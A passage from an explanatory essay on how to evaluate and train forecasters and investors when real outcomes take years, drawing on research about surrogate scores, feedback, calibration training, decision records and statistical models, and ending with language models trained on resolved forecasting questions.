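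This method works if the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures, and if those measures are related to the outcome in the same way for new participants as for earlier ones. A programme that taught people to interview well but gave them no lasting skills might raise early employment and cause the index to overestimate the long-term benefit. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California and found that employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

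For investments, the old data would be companies whose ten-year returns are known. A researcher could estimate how those returns depended on first-year sales growth, profit margins, customer retention and the price at purchase, and then apply the result to companies bought last year. To test the index, the researcher could check whether the investor's original rating of each old company still helps predict its return once the index is known. If it does, the investor knew something that the index leaves out, and scoring the investor's judgement by the index would be unfair.

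| Method | Stands in for the final outcome | Key assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full accuracy scoring | The crowd's forecast, for open questions | The crowd is right on average | Compare early rankings with final ones |
| Reciprocal scoring | Another group's median | The other group works hard and careful people reach similar answers | Use questions that soon have answers |
| Judge similarity | Other people's decisions | Others are usually right and do not share errors | Compare agreement with accuracy on settled cases |
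| Conditional question tree | An earlier event | The conditional probabilities are right | Check how people revise their forecasts, and eventually the outcome |
| Surrogate index | Several early measures | The early measures capture the whole long-term effect, and the old relationship still holds | Predict old cases whose outcomes are known |

### Interim forecasts for an investment

An investor can use these ideas without organising a tournament. Suppose they buy shares in a software company and give it a 60% chance of beating its benchmark over ten years. On the same day, they write down what they expect to happen next year and what other analysts expect.

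| Measure for next year | Investor's forecast | Other analysts' forecast | Result | Investor's squared error | Other analysts' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 15% | 10% | 14% | 1 | 16 |
| Operating profit margin | 20% | 20% | 16% | 16 | 16 |
| Customers retained | 92% | 88% | 93% | 1 | 25 |

After a year, the investor knows that they understood the customers better than other analysts did but did not foresee the rise in costs. This helps them work out which of their judgements to credit or blame for the investment's eventual result. The comparison with other analysts matters because the share price probably already reflects what those analysts expect.

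The results also arrive much more often. An investor who holds 20 companies for ten years each completes about two investments a year, but three interim forecasts a year for each company would produce 60 results. A recession would affect most of these results at once, so they are not independent, but they are still far more informative about the investor's understanding of businesses than two final returns.

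They say much less about the ten-year return. Suppose the investor thinks there is a 70% chance that the company will keep at least 90% of its customers next year. If it does, they would raise the chance of beating the benchmark to 66%, and if it does not, they would lower it to 46%. These figures are consistent with the original forecast, because

0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 46% = 60%.

But learning the answer would improve the expected Brier score of the ten-year forecast only from 0.24 to about 0.23, so nearly all the uncertainty about the return would remain.

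Much of that uncertainty is about the price that other investors will pay. If a company's earnings rise from $5 to $10 a share while its price-to-earnings ratio falls from 30 to 15, the share price stays at $150. An investor could predict revenue, margins and retention perfectly and still earn nothing apart from dividends. Investors should therefore forecast the price-to-earnings ratio too, and score that forecast separately from their forecasts about the business.

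Mauboussin and Callahan, who write for the investment group Counterpoint Global, also recommend that investors use written records and Brier scores as feedback. Such records take little effort to keep, but the investor has to decide in advance which measures matter. Someone who chooses the measures a year later can easily pick the ones on which they did well.

### Learning to predict the proxy

The main objection to all these methods is that people learn to predict whatever determines their score. Suppose an investor has good reason to give an event an 80% chance, but the crowd gives it 60%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the crowd's forecast, the investor is penalised 0.04 for answering honestly and nothing for copying the crowd. Yet if 80% is the correct probability, the honest forecast has an expected squared error 0.04 lower than the copied one when scored on the final outcome.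 The proxy therefore penalises the investor for useful knowledge that the crowd lacks.

Lehmann describes a game in which two players win points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will score better by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is. People can also cooperate to cheat. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, people who repeatedly earned money for matching each other's reports soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People who received a fixed payment were more truthful. The experiment made cheating unusually easy and honesty effortless, so it probably overstates the danger in a forecasting tournament.

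Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team members anonymous, using more than two teams and having outside judges assess people's explanations. Large teams should also make it safer to use information that few people have. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This helps with public information that takes some effort to find, but not with an insight an investor has gained from years of work in an industry, which the other team may have almost no chance of finding.

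Investors can better guard against copying by locking in forecasts before anyone sees the crowd's view, then scoring them against a consensus formed later by people who will themselves be judged on outcomes. Evaluators can also reduce the problem by comparing every score with what a copier would have received. *The Copier Line* discusses this issue in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting that gives systems a recent market price for some questions. A system could repeat that price, so only an improvement on it would show additional skill.

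Even a small chance of being scored against the actual outcome can give people a reason to forecast honestly. Lehmann notes that rules such as the Brier score still reward honest forecasts if organisers check only some of them. A firm could pay part of each bonus on interim results and hold back the rest until the final returns are known. The deferred part would have to be large enough to matter to someone who may leave the firm before then.

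Interim measures need protection against manipulation too. An analyst paid for accurate revenue forecasts may choose companies with predictable revenue, whether or not their shares are good investments. An investor with influence over a company may press it to cut research, which raises margins now and harms the business later. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) analyses how to combine several measures when people can distort them by spending effort or money. In the paper's model, the most accurate score gives some measures less weight than would otherwise be best, to discourage distortion, and others more, to keep the score correct on average. To use this result, a firm would need a good idea of how easily people can distort each measure.

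Organisers can also try to correct for a crowd's bias. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, which estimate how often a proxy for the outcome is wrong and adjust the scores to compensate. But estimating that error rate requires either real outcomes or assumptions about how people make errors. If everyone shares a mistaken belief about the next ten years, their forecasts alone may not reveal it.

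### Finding skilled people and making people more skilled

Most of this evidence concerns finding people who are already skilled. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups, or even single forecasters, can approach the accuracy of much larger crowds if they are chosen because their forecasts are close to the crowd's. Actual results are usually a better guide when they are available. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of predicting a forecaster's accuracy, including scores for the quality of their written reasoning. Accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.70. Reasoning quality predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than past accuracy did, but its correlation was only 0.16.

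These correlations can help an organiser choose whom to listen to, but they don't show a forecaster how to improve. Atanasov and Himmelstein make the same point about their own review. A forecaster who learns that they rank in the bottom half still does not know whether they overreacted to news, ignored past frequencies or misunderstood the subject. A firm that gives more money to its best forecasters may get better results even if nobody's judgement improves.

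The reciprocal scoring experiment made forecasts more accurate, but probably by encouraging effort, since people made all their forecasts in one session and had no results to learn from. Interim forecasts have more potential to build skill because investors can see which belief was wrong, and often enough to notice a pattern. A firm could test whether interim forecasts build skill in the way suggested earlier for therapists. It would give regular scores to some analysts, chosen at random, then stop after two or three years and compare both groups' forecasts for companies they had never studied.

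## Training and practice when real outcomes come late

An analyst who makes interim forecasts still waits a year to learn from the first result. Analysts can learn some things sooner by studying past cases whose outcomes are already known, practicing on computer-simulated cases, or building habits that are useful whatever the outcome.

### Why outcomes alone teach poorly

In his 1980 article *In one word: Not from experience*, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that nobody had shown that experience improves people's judgements, according to Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999). He blamed several habits, including a preference for evidence that confirms what people already think. He also contrasted experience with formal teaching. *Behavioral Decision Theory* explains that people learning from experience may not know there is anything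 to learn. If they do, they may not know what it is, and they may be unable to tell afterwards whether they have learned it.

Participants in Brehmer's own experiments had trouble learning even with quick feedback. They typically saw a cue, predicted a number and immediately saw the correct number, which the cue only partly determined. If the correct number is twice the cue plus or minus a random amount, a cue of 10 might be followed by 23 on one trial and 16 on another. Someone who expects an exact rule will decide that doubling the cue is wrong and look for something more complicated. Holzworth describes a 1981 experiment in which 32 high school students did not realise that a straight line was the best rule and tried to account for the random variation with more elaborate rules. In other experiments, telling people that the task was partly random, and what strategy to use, did not help.

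People do learn simple relationships from outcomes, so Brehmer's title overstates the case. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 57 people learned to predict a number from three cues. Over 200 trials, their predictions correlated at about 0.73 with the correct answers, when the best possible was 0.83. After 40 trials, they gave the three cues clearly different weights, in the right order. The psychologist Joshua Klayman found that students could even use outcomes to discover cues nobody had pointed out, especially if they could design their own experiments.

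How much practice helps also depends on the task. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) had people judge from noisy signals whether a system had changed. Each person practised for 20 rounds in one of 12 environments. People improved on average, but significantly in some environments and hardly at all in others, depending largely on how consistent the feedback was.

An investor who completes two investments a year would need 20 years to get 40 outcomes and a century to get 200. Noisy outcomes can also make someone who already knows the right rule perform worse. Holzworth describes a 1977 study by Howson in which everyone first received complete instructions for a prediction task. Those who then saw noisy outcomes did worse than those who saw none. People who switched from no feedback to noisy outcomes thought they were becoming more accurate when they were getting worse.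 A third group, which received "calculated" feedback, apparently the answer that the correct formula would give, did best. *Feedback effects on Performance* cites a similar result from 1984, in which people who ignored outcome feedback did better at a complex decision task.

### Telling people how the cues work

Cognitive feedback is information about how cues relate to outcomes and how the judge uses them. Imagine an investor who rates companies by how many customers they keep and how persuasive their chief executive is. A researcher finds old companies whose ten-year results are known, has the investor rate them without seeing those results, and calculates these correlations:

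| | Customer retention | Chief executive's persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ten-year results | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with the investor's ratings | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The first row is task information, because it describes the world. The second is cognitive information, because it describes the investor. If the two cues are unrelated, and anything else that affects the ratings has nothing to do with the results, the correlation between the ratings and the results is

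0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20.

This figure is functional validity information, a measure of how well the investor's ratings work. If the investor swapped the weights they now give to retention and persuasiveness, the correlation would rise to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.35. The maximum with these two cues is 0.41. An investor would need more than 100 completed investments to establish from their own results that retention is the better cue.

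In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research on cognitive feedback. According to Holzworth, they concluded that it improves judgement and that task information is the part that helps. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) then tested the parts separately in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They asked 133 students to predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four kinds of feedback or none, and made predictions again. All three groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback. Students who learned only how they had used the cues did no better than those who received no feedback, and adding this to task information brought no further benefit.

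Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, found the same pattern with 323 students. Whether the feedback came as numbers or graphs made little difference. The pattern makes sense because an investor who learns that they rely heavily on persuasiveness still doesn't know whether this is a mistake.

Cognitive feedback is not always better than outcome feedback. In a 1981 experiment that Holzworth describes, people learned just as well from outcomes when the names of the cues already suggested the right relationships. In another study, 27 women received different kinds of feedback over five days and developed different strategies, but were about equally accurate.

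The most practical evidence comes from medicine. Wigton and colleagues (1990) gave 11 experienced doctors a lecture on sore throats, followed by computer sessions one, three and six months later. The doctors estimated the chance that each simulated patient had a positive throat culture, and the computer gave them cognitive feedback. By the end, their estimates were better calibrated and closer to those of a statistical model. In an earlier study, medical students learned to diagnose urinary infections. Those who saw how their weighting of symptoms compared with the correct weighting became more accurate than those who saw only the right diagnosis. Both studies were small and used simulated patients, so they do not establish that the doctors or students would do better with real ones.

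Investors could learn from a table of correlations in an afternoon, but someone must first collect past outcomes to produce it. The table may also be out of date, and share prices may already reflect the correlations.

### Living through simulated decades

Many people find probabilities hard to understand from a description but easy to learn from a series of examples. Say 1% of companies commit fraud, and an automatic check flags 80% of the fraudulent companies and 10% of the honest ones. The chance that a flagged company is fraudulent is

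(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 7.5%.

People often greatly overestimate the share of flagged companies that are frauds, because the check catches most frauds. Someone who clicked through 100 simulated flagged companies would see about seven or eight frauds and could estimate the share without algebra.

*Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) examined when experiencing simulated outcomes leads to better judgements of probability than a description does. *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* (Soyer, 2015) summarises two experiments. In the first, people with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, both with and without seeing simulated outcomes one at a time. In the second, people used the results of a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. In both experiments, even people with no statistical training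 became accurate after seeing the simulated outcomes. Hogarth and colleagues describe such simulations as deliberately built kind environments, and report that participants were also confident in their answers.

This method is suited to correcting the error finance chiefs made when they gave far too narrow ranges for the stock market. Suppose a fund's yearly returns average 5% with a standard deviation of 17%, measured as logarithms so that they can be added across years. The fund has a 38% chance of losing money in one year and an 18% chance of being down after ten. An investor could watch 100 simulated decades in a few minutes, and about 18 would end in a loss.

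Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, tested four ways of showing people an investment's risk. Participants learned about a risky fund from figures, by drawing possible returns one at a time, from a graph, or from a tool that combined these, and then divided money between that fund and a risk-free one. People who used the combined tool put more money into the risky fund and remembered its expected return and chance of loss more accurately. The better recall is a clear benefit, but taking more risk is an improvement only for people who would otherwise have taken too little.

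An investor can learn from a simulation only what its designer assumed. If the fund's true average return is 2% rather than 5%, its chance of a loss over ten years is more than a third, and 100 simulated decades will have made the investor confident in too low a figure. As Merton's work showed, designers know least about the average return. Investors can use simulated decades to learn how widely results vary, but not which companies to buy.

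### Past cases with the ending hidden

An investor can practice choosing companies on old cases. A trainer gives the investor what was known about a company in, say, 2008, asks for the probability that it would beat its benchmark over ten years, and then reveals the result. It takes roughly 620 cases to distinguish someone who is right 55% of the time from a guesser, provided the cases are independent. An investor who did 30 a week would finish them in about five months.

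The trainer should choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how the companies fared, such as taking every tenth company in a share index on a certain date, including those that later went bankrupt. Each file should contain only documents from before that date, in their original versions, because companies sometimes revise old accounts. Cases should also come from several decades, because a hundred companies from 2008 all went through the same financial crisis. After each set of cases, the investor should see how each company turned out and how often similar companies succeeded.

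Investors practising on past cases can often work out the result even when it is left out. They may recognise a famous company from its products, or remember that banks did badly after 2008. The person preparing the file may also include a minor warning about debt because they know that debt later ruined the company. A computer could extract the same facts for every company, and the trainer could remove names and rescale the figures. These steps make companies harder to recognise, but they also remove some of the detail that skilled intuition might depend on.

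The trainer can check for leaks by asking investors, after each forecast, whether they recognised the company. For example, an investor might get 61 of 100 forecasts right, when guessing would give less than a 2% chance of getting at least 61. But if they recognised 20 of the companies and got 19 of those right, they got only 42 of the other 80 right, which is hardly better than guessing.

Case collections written for teaching tend to favour dramatic successes and failures. Investors can learn from them how useful a cue is but still badly misjudge the odds of success. If 80% of great successes and 40% of other companies have a founder in charge, a set with 50 of each will contain 60 founder-led companies, of which 40, or 67%, are great successes. But if only one company in ten is a great success in reality, the figure among founder-led companies is 18%. The set correctly shows that founder-led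 companies are twice as common among the great successes as among the others. An investor who also knows the one-in-ten base rate can work out the 18%, but one who relies on a feeling learned from the cases will be far too optimistic. If the set leaves out the failures altogether, the investor can't even learn how useful the cue is.

The medical studies with simulated patients suggest that practice on prepared cases can improve judgement, though the learners also received task information. The studies are weaker evidence for investing, where the cues are less reliable and change more over time.

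### Calibration drills and an hour of training

Calibration is easier to practise because almost any question with a known answer will do. A person answers general knowledge questions, says how sure they are of each answer, and sees how often they were right at each level of confidence. If someone is right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, about 20 such answers are enough to reveal the error.

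In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested training of this kind, with 200 questions in each session. People improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But it carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. *Behavioral Decision Theory* likewise concludes that such training has limited effects on other tasks. Learning to be 70% sure instead of 90% sure about the length of a river may not help an investor whose forecasts are wrong for a different reason, such as ignoring how rarely fast growth lasts.

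The Good Judgment Project tested broader training on real forecasts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a module that the project gave to randomly chosen participants, who needed about an hour to read it. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. In the first year, some participants received a separate module on thinking through scenarios. The project later merged the two modules and revised the combined version after studying its best forecasters.

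Chang, Tetlock and two colleagues reported in 2016 that trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years of the tournament, with Brier scores 6% to 11% better. These percentages understate the reduction in avoidable error, because part of every Brier score is uncertainty that nobody could remove. If untrained forecasters average 0.20 and the best possible score is 0.15, a 10% improvement to 0.18 removes two fifths of the avoidable error.

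Trained people also made more forecasts per question, so some of the benefit may have come from keeping their forecasts up to date. Kokotajlo reports that the training also had a direct effect. When trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, only comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events, were significantly associated with accuracy. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so this is only suggestive evidence that comparison classes help. But it is encouraging for tasks with slow feedback, because an investor can immediately look up how many companies with 20% sales growth sustained it for ten years.

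The tournament's questions generally took between a month and a year to resolve, and the organisers avoided questions whose answers seemed nearly certain. The results are therefore weak evidence about ten-year forecasts or rare disasters. The project also kept revising the course, so four years of better scores do not show that the benefit of a single hour of training lasts four years.

### What to write down before the outcome

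Training may improve an investor's next forecast, but to learn from the eventual result, the investor must still know what they believed when they made the forecast. A decision record preserves those beliefs and should be specific enough for someone else to judge them years later.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability | 60% that the shares beat their benchmark over the ten years to June 2036 |
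| Reasons | Customers find it hard to leave, and other investors expect more competition than is likely |
| Expected events | At least 90% of customers stay in each of the first three years, and a second product is profitable by 2030 |
| Signs of a mistake | A large customer leaves for a cheaper rival |
| Review dates | After each year's accounts, and in June 2036 |

The investor should set the review dates in advance. Someone who opens the record only when the price falls will examine their failures more closely than their successes. If the investor's view changes, they should add a dated entry and leave the original unchanged. After many investments, they can group the records by their reason for investing and see whether judgements about customer loyalty turn out better than judgements about new products.

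A written record protects the original forecast from hindsight bias, because an investor who later remembers saying 70% can look back and see 40%. The record is less reliable about the investor's reasons, since people may leave out an embarrassing motive or be unaware of what influenced them.

There is much less evidence that keeping records improves decisions. In the 1981 experiment with high school students, memory aids somewhat improved predictions, but the students still failed to find the best rule. That task gave them immediate outcomes. An investor who has completed eight investments has only eight outcomes to learn from, even with perfect records.

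A trial that measured returns would have to be large. If records raised an investor's yearly excess return by half a percentage point, and luck gave each investor's result a standard deviation of four points, a one-year trial would need about 790 investors in each group, and a five-year trial about 160. Testing whether records improve calibration or interim forecasts would be easier, but as with other proxies, those improvements might not lead to better returns.

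### Judging the reasoning or the result

A firm can use the records to hold analysts accountable for their results, for how they reached their decisions, or for both. Results seem fairer because anyone can see them, but they serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) point out in *Learning From Feedback* that a result both gives information about the task and evaluates the person. For example, a student may get a poor grade because the essay was bad or because the teacher is strict.

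In five experiments, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues varied how severely they punished errors. Participants saw a number, made a decision, and received

500 − a × (error)²

points, without knowing the formula. With a = 0.01, an error of 50 earned 475 points. With a = 0.5, the same error cost 750 points. People learned best when the penalties were moderate. If the penalties were very lenient, good and bad decisions earned almost the same score. If they were very harsh, people seemed to be failing even when they were close to the right answer, which encourages them to abandon good strategies. Paying people for performance helped when the scoring was lenient but not when it was harsh.

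Other experiments suggest that pressure for results can make people abandon good strategies in noisy tasks. Holzworth describes a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people had a rule that gave the right answer 70% of the time. Those the researchers paid for accuracy did worse than those with no financial incentive, partly because their judgments were less consistent. In a 1989 study, students predicting share prices from three cues tried more strategies and predicted less accurately when they had a specific, difficult accuracy target than when they only had to do their best.

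These findings support judging analysts by their process. A manager can check on the day of a decision, rather than ten years later, whether an analyst looked up a comparison class, considered which expectations the price already reflected and gave a clear probability. Because the result is not yet known, luck cannot hide careless work. But this works only if the manager knows which steps lead to good decisions. Otherwise, analysts may learn to write impressive documents or follow a checklist that does not improve accuracy.

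The best direct comparison of accountability for process and accountability for results favours results more than the laboratory studies would suggest. In 2017 Chang and colleagues reported a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than those with no accountability, and accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for process. But people who were accountable for process shared more useful knowledge. Tournament forecasters get many results within months, so their scores are informative, whereas an analyst who completes two investments a year would mostly be judged on luck. A firm could reasonably judge such an analyst by their process and interim forecasts, and give final results more weight as they accumulate.

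Feedback from a manager can also hurt performance. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 results from many kinds of work and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that the effect depends on whether feedback directs attention to the task or to the self. If so, telling analysts that they gave too much weight to recent growth should help more than telling them that they rank in the bottom quarter.

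### How the methods rank

The methods below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they produce lasting gains on real tasks with slow outcomes. None has strong evidence over ten years, so the order depends mainly on whether researchers tested the method on real judgements, assigned people to it at random and followed them for a long time.

| Rank | Method | Best evidence | Main weakness for a ten-year judgement |
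|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short forecasting course | Randomised comparisons on real questions in four tournament years | Questions resolved within about a year |
| 2 | Accountability for process and results | A randomised ten-month tournament | Results were plentiful, and the benefit may stop when the accountability does |
| 3 | Task information | Many laboratory experiments and small medical studies | Simulated cases, and the relationships may change |
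| 4 | Simulated experience | Experiments on probability problems and investment choices | Teaches the designer's assumptions about risk |
| 5 | Calibration drills | Experiments showing rapid improvement | Limited transfer to other tasks |
| 6 | Practice on past cases | Studies with simulated patients | Leaks, biased selection and little evidence from investing |
| 7 | Decision records | A small benefit from memory aids in the laboratory | Evidence for better returns is very thin |

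Better research could change this order, and a method's rank is a poor guide to the effort it requires. Decision records rank last but take little effort to keep, and an investor needs them to check whether any of the other methods worked. Practice on past cases may have more potential than its rank suggests, because it can provide hundreds of outcomes for the exact judgement the investor wants to improve.

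A firm could test whether practising on past cases improves analysts' judgement without waiting ten years. It would randomly choose half of its analysts to practise on companies from the 1990s and early 2000s, then ask everyone to judge unfamiliar companies from the early 2010s, whose ten-year results are already known. If practice raised the share of correct calls from 50% to 55%, about 1,240 independent judgements in each group would probably be enough to detect the improvement. Twenty-five analysts per group could make that many by judging 50 companies each. Because the test companies come from a later decade, the trial would also show whether lessons from one period hold in the next.

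## Rules, structured procedures and statistical models

Even a well-trained analyst may weigh the same facts differently on different days. A firm can reduce this problem by using a formula for part of the judgement, or by having people follow fixed steps before they reach a view. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical rules with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. According to Kahneman and Klein, the rules predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence more accurately in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had.

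### Why a formula can use weaker cues

A formula can draw on far more cases than one person sees. If a cue has a correlation of 0.1 with ten-year results, an investor who completes two investments a year would need about three centuries of results to detect it. A researcher with independent records of 5,000 companies could detect it at once, because chance alone typically produces a correlation of only about 0.014 (1/√5,000) in a sample that size.

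A formula also gives a weak cue the same weight every time, whereas a person who knows about the cue may still forget it when a company has a charming founder or a frightening lawsuit.

In 2000, Grove and four colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with experts, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65. The formulas were much more accurate at predicting college grades, throat infections and job turnover, among other things. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl had also concluded from 136 studies that formulas almost always do at least as well as people.

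Kahneman and Klein warn against reading these results as proof that experts are incompetent. Most of the tasks were noisy or complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies did not show experts missing strong cues, which people usually learn to spot if they get enough quick feedback. Researchers could also include only tasks that had enough cases with known outcomes to build a formula, which rules out many long-term judgements.

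### A model of the judge

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg showed that a statistical model of an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' diagnoses were already known from other evidence. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their approach inconsistently. A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found the same effect across many kinds of judgement.

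An investment firm could build such a model without waiting ten years, because the model requires only the investor's ratings, not the outcomes. However, it would also reproduce the investor's mistakes. In the earlier example of cognitive feedback, the investor relied more on a chief executive's persuasiveness than on customer retention, and their ratings correlated only 0.20 with ten-year results. The two cues explained 0.3² + 0.8² = 73% of the variation in the ratings. If the rest was noise, the predictions of a model of the investor would correlate 0.20/√0.73, or 0.23, with ten-year results.

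| Way of rating companies | Correlation with ten-year results | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The investor's own ratings | 0.20 | Nothing further |
| A model of the investor | 0.23 | A set of the investor's ratings |
| Equal weight for both cues | 0.35 | Knowing which cues matter, and in which direction |
| The best weights | 0.41 | Many past outcomes |

Equal weights do well here because both cues are useful and the investor had relied mainly on the weaker one. If the investor added eight useless cues and gave all ten the same weight, the correlation would fall to 0.16. A firm with few outcomes may therefore gain more from choosing a short list of sensible cues than from estimating exact weights.

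### When a firm can build a useful algorithm

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using an algorithm. They consider personal loans a good use and say algorithms have made lending decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. Ten-year investments are much less suitable.

| Condition | Personal loans | Ten-year investments in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | Lenders record income, debts and past repayments | Accounts are available, but few databases record a manager's judgement or a company's culture |
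| A reliable, measurable outcome | The borrower repays or defaults | The return is measurable, but ten years late |
| A body of similar cases | Lenders have many similar borrowers | One investor has few, and companies in a large database go through the same booms and crises |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Lenders make the same decision many times | A large firm could justify it, but a private investor might not |
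| Little risk that change will make the algorithm obsolete | Lenders can see new defaults and update the algorithm | Industries change, and prices adjust once other investors use the same cues |

Delay makes several of these problems worse, because a firm that wants more ten-year results must use older, less relevant cases. Researchers can get many more cases by measuring an earlier outcome. Lyonnet and Stern (2022) used French administrative records on 123,511 new firms, in four groups founded between 1998 and 2010. They trained an algorithm on the first three groups to predict performance five years after founding, using more than 400 features of the firms and their founders. The records included firms that failed, so survivorship did not distort them. The algorithm predicted how well a business would operate, but an investor also needs to know whether its price is too high.

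### Business angels against an algorithm

Blohm, Antretter and colleagues (2020), in *It’s a Peoples Game, Isn’t It?!*, compared an algorithm with 255 business angels who had each made at least three investments through a large European platform. Between December 2013 and June 2018, 623 young companies pitched to the platform's members, who invested in 51. Those 51 investments were too few to train an algorithm on returns, so the researchers trained it to predict survival, using the 572 companies that the angels had not funded.

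The algorithm then ranked the 51 funded companies by risk of failure. Given two companies, it correctly predicted which would survive longer only 60% of the time. Blohm and colleagues still found that portfolios of the companies it rated safest did better than the average angel's portfolio.

| Portfolio | Average yearly return |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 7.26% |
| All angels | 2.56% |
| Less experienced angels | 0.31% |
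| More experienced angels | 5.20% |
| More experienced angels with high scores on all three biases | 2.87% |
| More experienced angels with low scores on all three biases | 22.75% |

The three biases were overconfidence, loss aversion and a preference for companies in the angel investor's own country. Blohm and colleagues conclude that experience helps angels beat the algorithm only if they also control their biases.

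The measures of bias make this conclusion doubtful. An angel counted as overconfident if one of their investments was unusually large for them, and as loss-averse if they invested mostly in later-stage companies. So the angels with "low loss aversion" were those who invested in younger companies. If younger companies happened to do well in these few years, their investors would look less biased and more skilled.

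All the returns came from the same 51 companies and were based mostly on the platform's estimates of what those companies were worth. The study's tests treat 32,500 simulated portfolios as independent observations, which greatly overstates the certainty that the results would hold for another 51 companies. The algorithm also relied on human judgment, because it chose only among companies that angels had already picked. The study provides stronger evidence that an algorithm could help angels choose companies than that angels need to overcome particular biases.

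The cue that contributed most to the algorithm's predictions was how negative a company's Twitter posts were in its first year. Few angel investors would discover such a cue from their own investments. It could also stop working if young companies moved to another site, or if founders learned that investors were tracking negative posts.

Other research also gives reasons to doubt unaided judgement of start-ups. *Man vs. Machine in Predicting Successful Entrepreneurs* reports that judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition did not correlate with firms' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Simple facts such as the entrepreneur's age, measured ability and industry had some predictive power. Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes the economist Diag Davenport's use of an algorithm to examine $9 billion of venture capital investments.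 Davenport found that investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds, such as where they had studied, and estimated that investing in shares or bonds instead of the weakest start-ups would have earned another $900 million.

### Procedures that leave the judgement to people

A firm that cannot build an algorithm can still change how its people make decisions. Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, which Klein devised. A team describes its plan, then imagines that it has been carried out and failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure. A facilitator then collects the reasons around the table, starting with the leader.

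The premortem makes it acceptable to criticise a plan that the group has begun to support. It also relies on a 1989 finding by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington that people think of more reasons for an outcome when told that it is certain. But more reasons do not necessarily lead to better decisions, and Kahneman and Klein cite no trial that measured whether teams made better decisions after a premortem.

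Before buying a company, investors could imagine that it is 2036 and the shares have lost half their value, then write down possible reasons. These can go into the decision record as signs of a mistake to look for. Investors should also estimate how likely each reason is, since a frightening story may be very unlikely. But ten independent ways to fail, each with a 3% chance, add up to a 26% chance that at least one will happen.

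In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend rating separate factors before forming an overall view. An investment team might rate a company's customers, finances, managers and price, with different people rating each one where possible, and discuss whether to buy only after seeing all the ratings. This keeps a strong first impression from influencing everything else. By the earlier formula for overlapping bets, six ratings whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ratings, while six with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to four.

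Kahneman tried a structured procedure in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He told interviewers to score recruits on six traits, one at a time, and then to close their eyes and give an overall rating. By his account, the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive rating did about as well as the sum. This suggests that intuition can be useful once a person has considered the facts separately. But this is one organisation's experience, and the army could check its predictions within months. An investment firm would have to choose its factors with much less evidence about which ones matter.

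### Language models as forecasters

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can practise forecasting on thousands of questions that already have answers. A developer gives the model a past question, scores its forecast against the outcome, and adjusts the model to improve its score. The model gets feedback on more forecasts in a few days than an investor gets in a lifetime. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, describes a small model called Foresight-32B that developers trained this way. On questions held back from training, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a general model about seven times its size.

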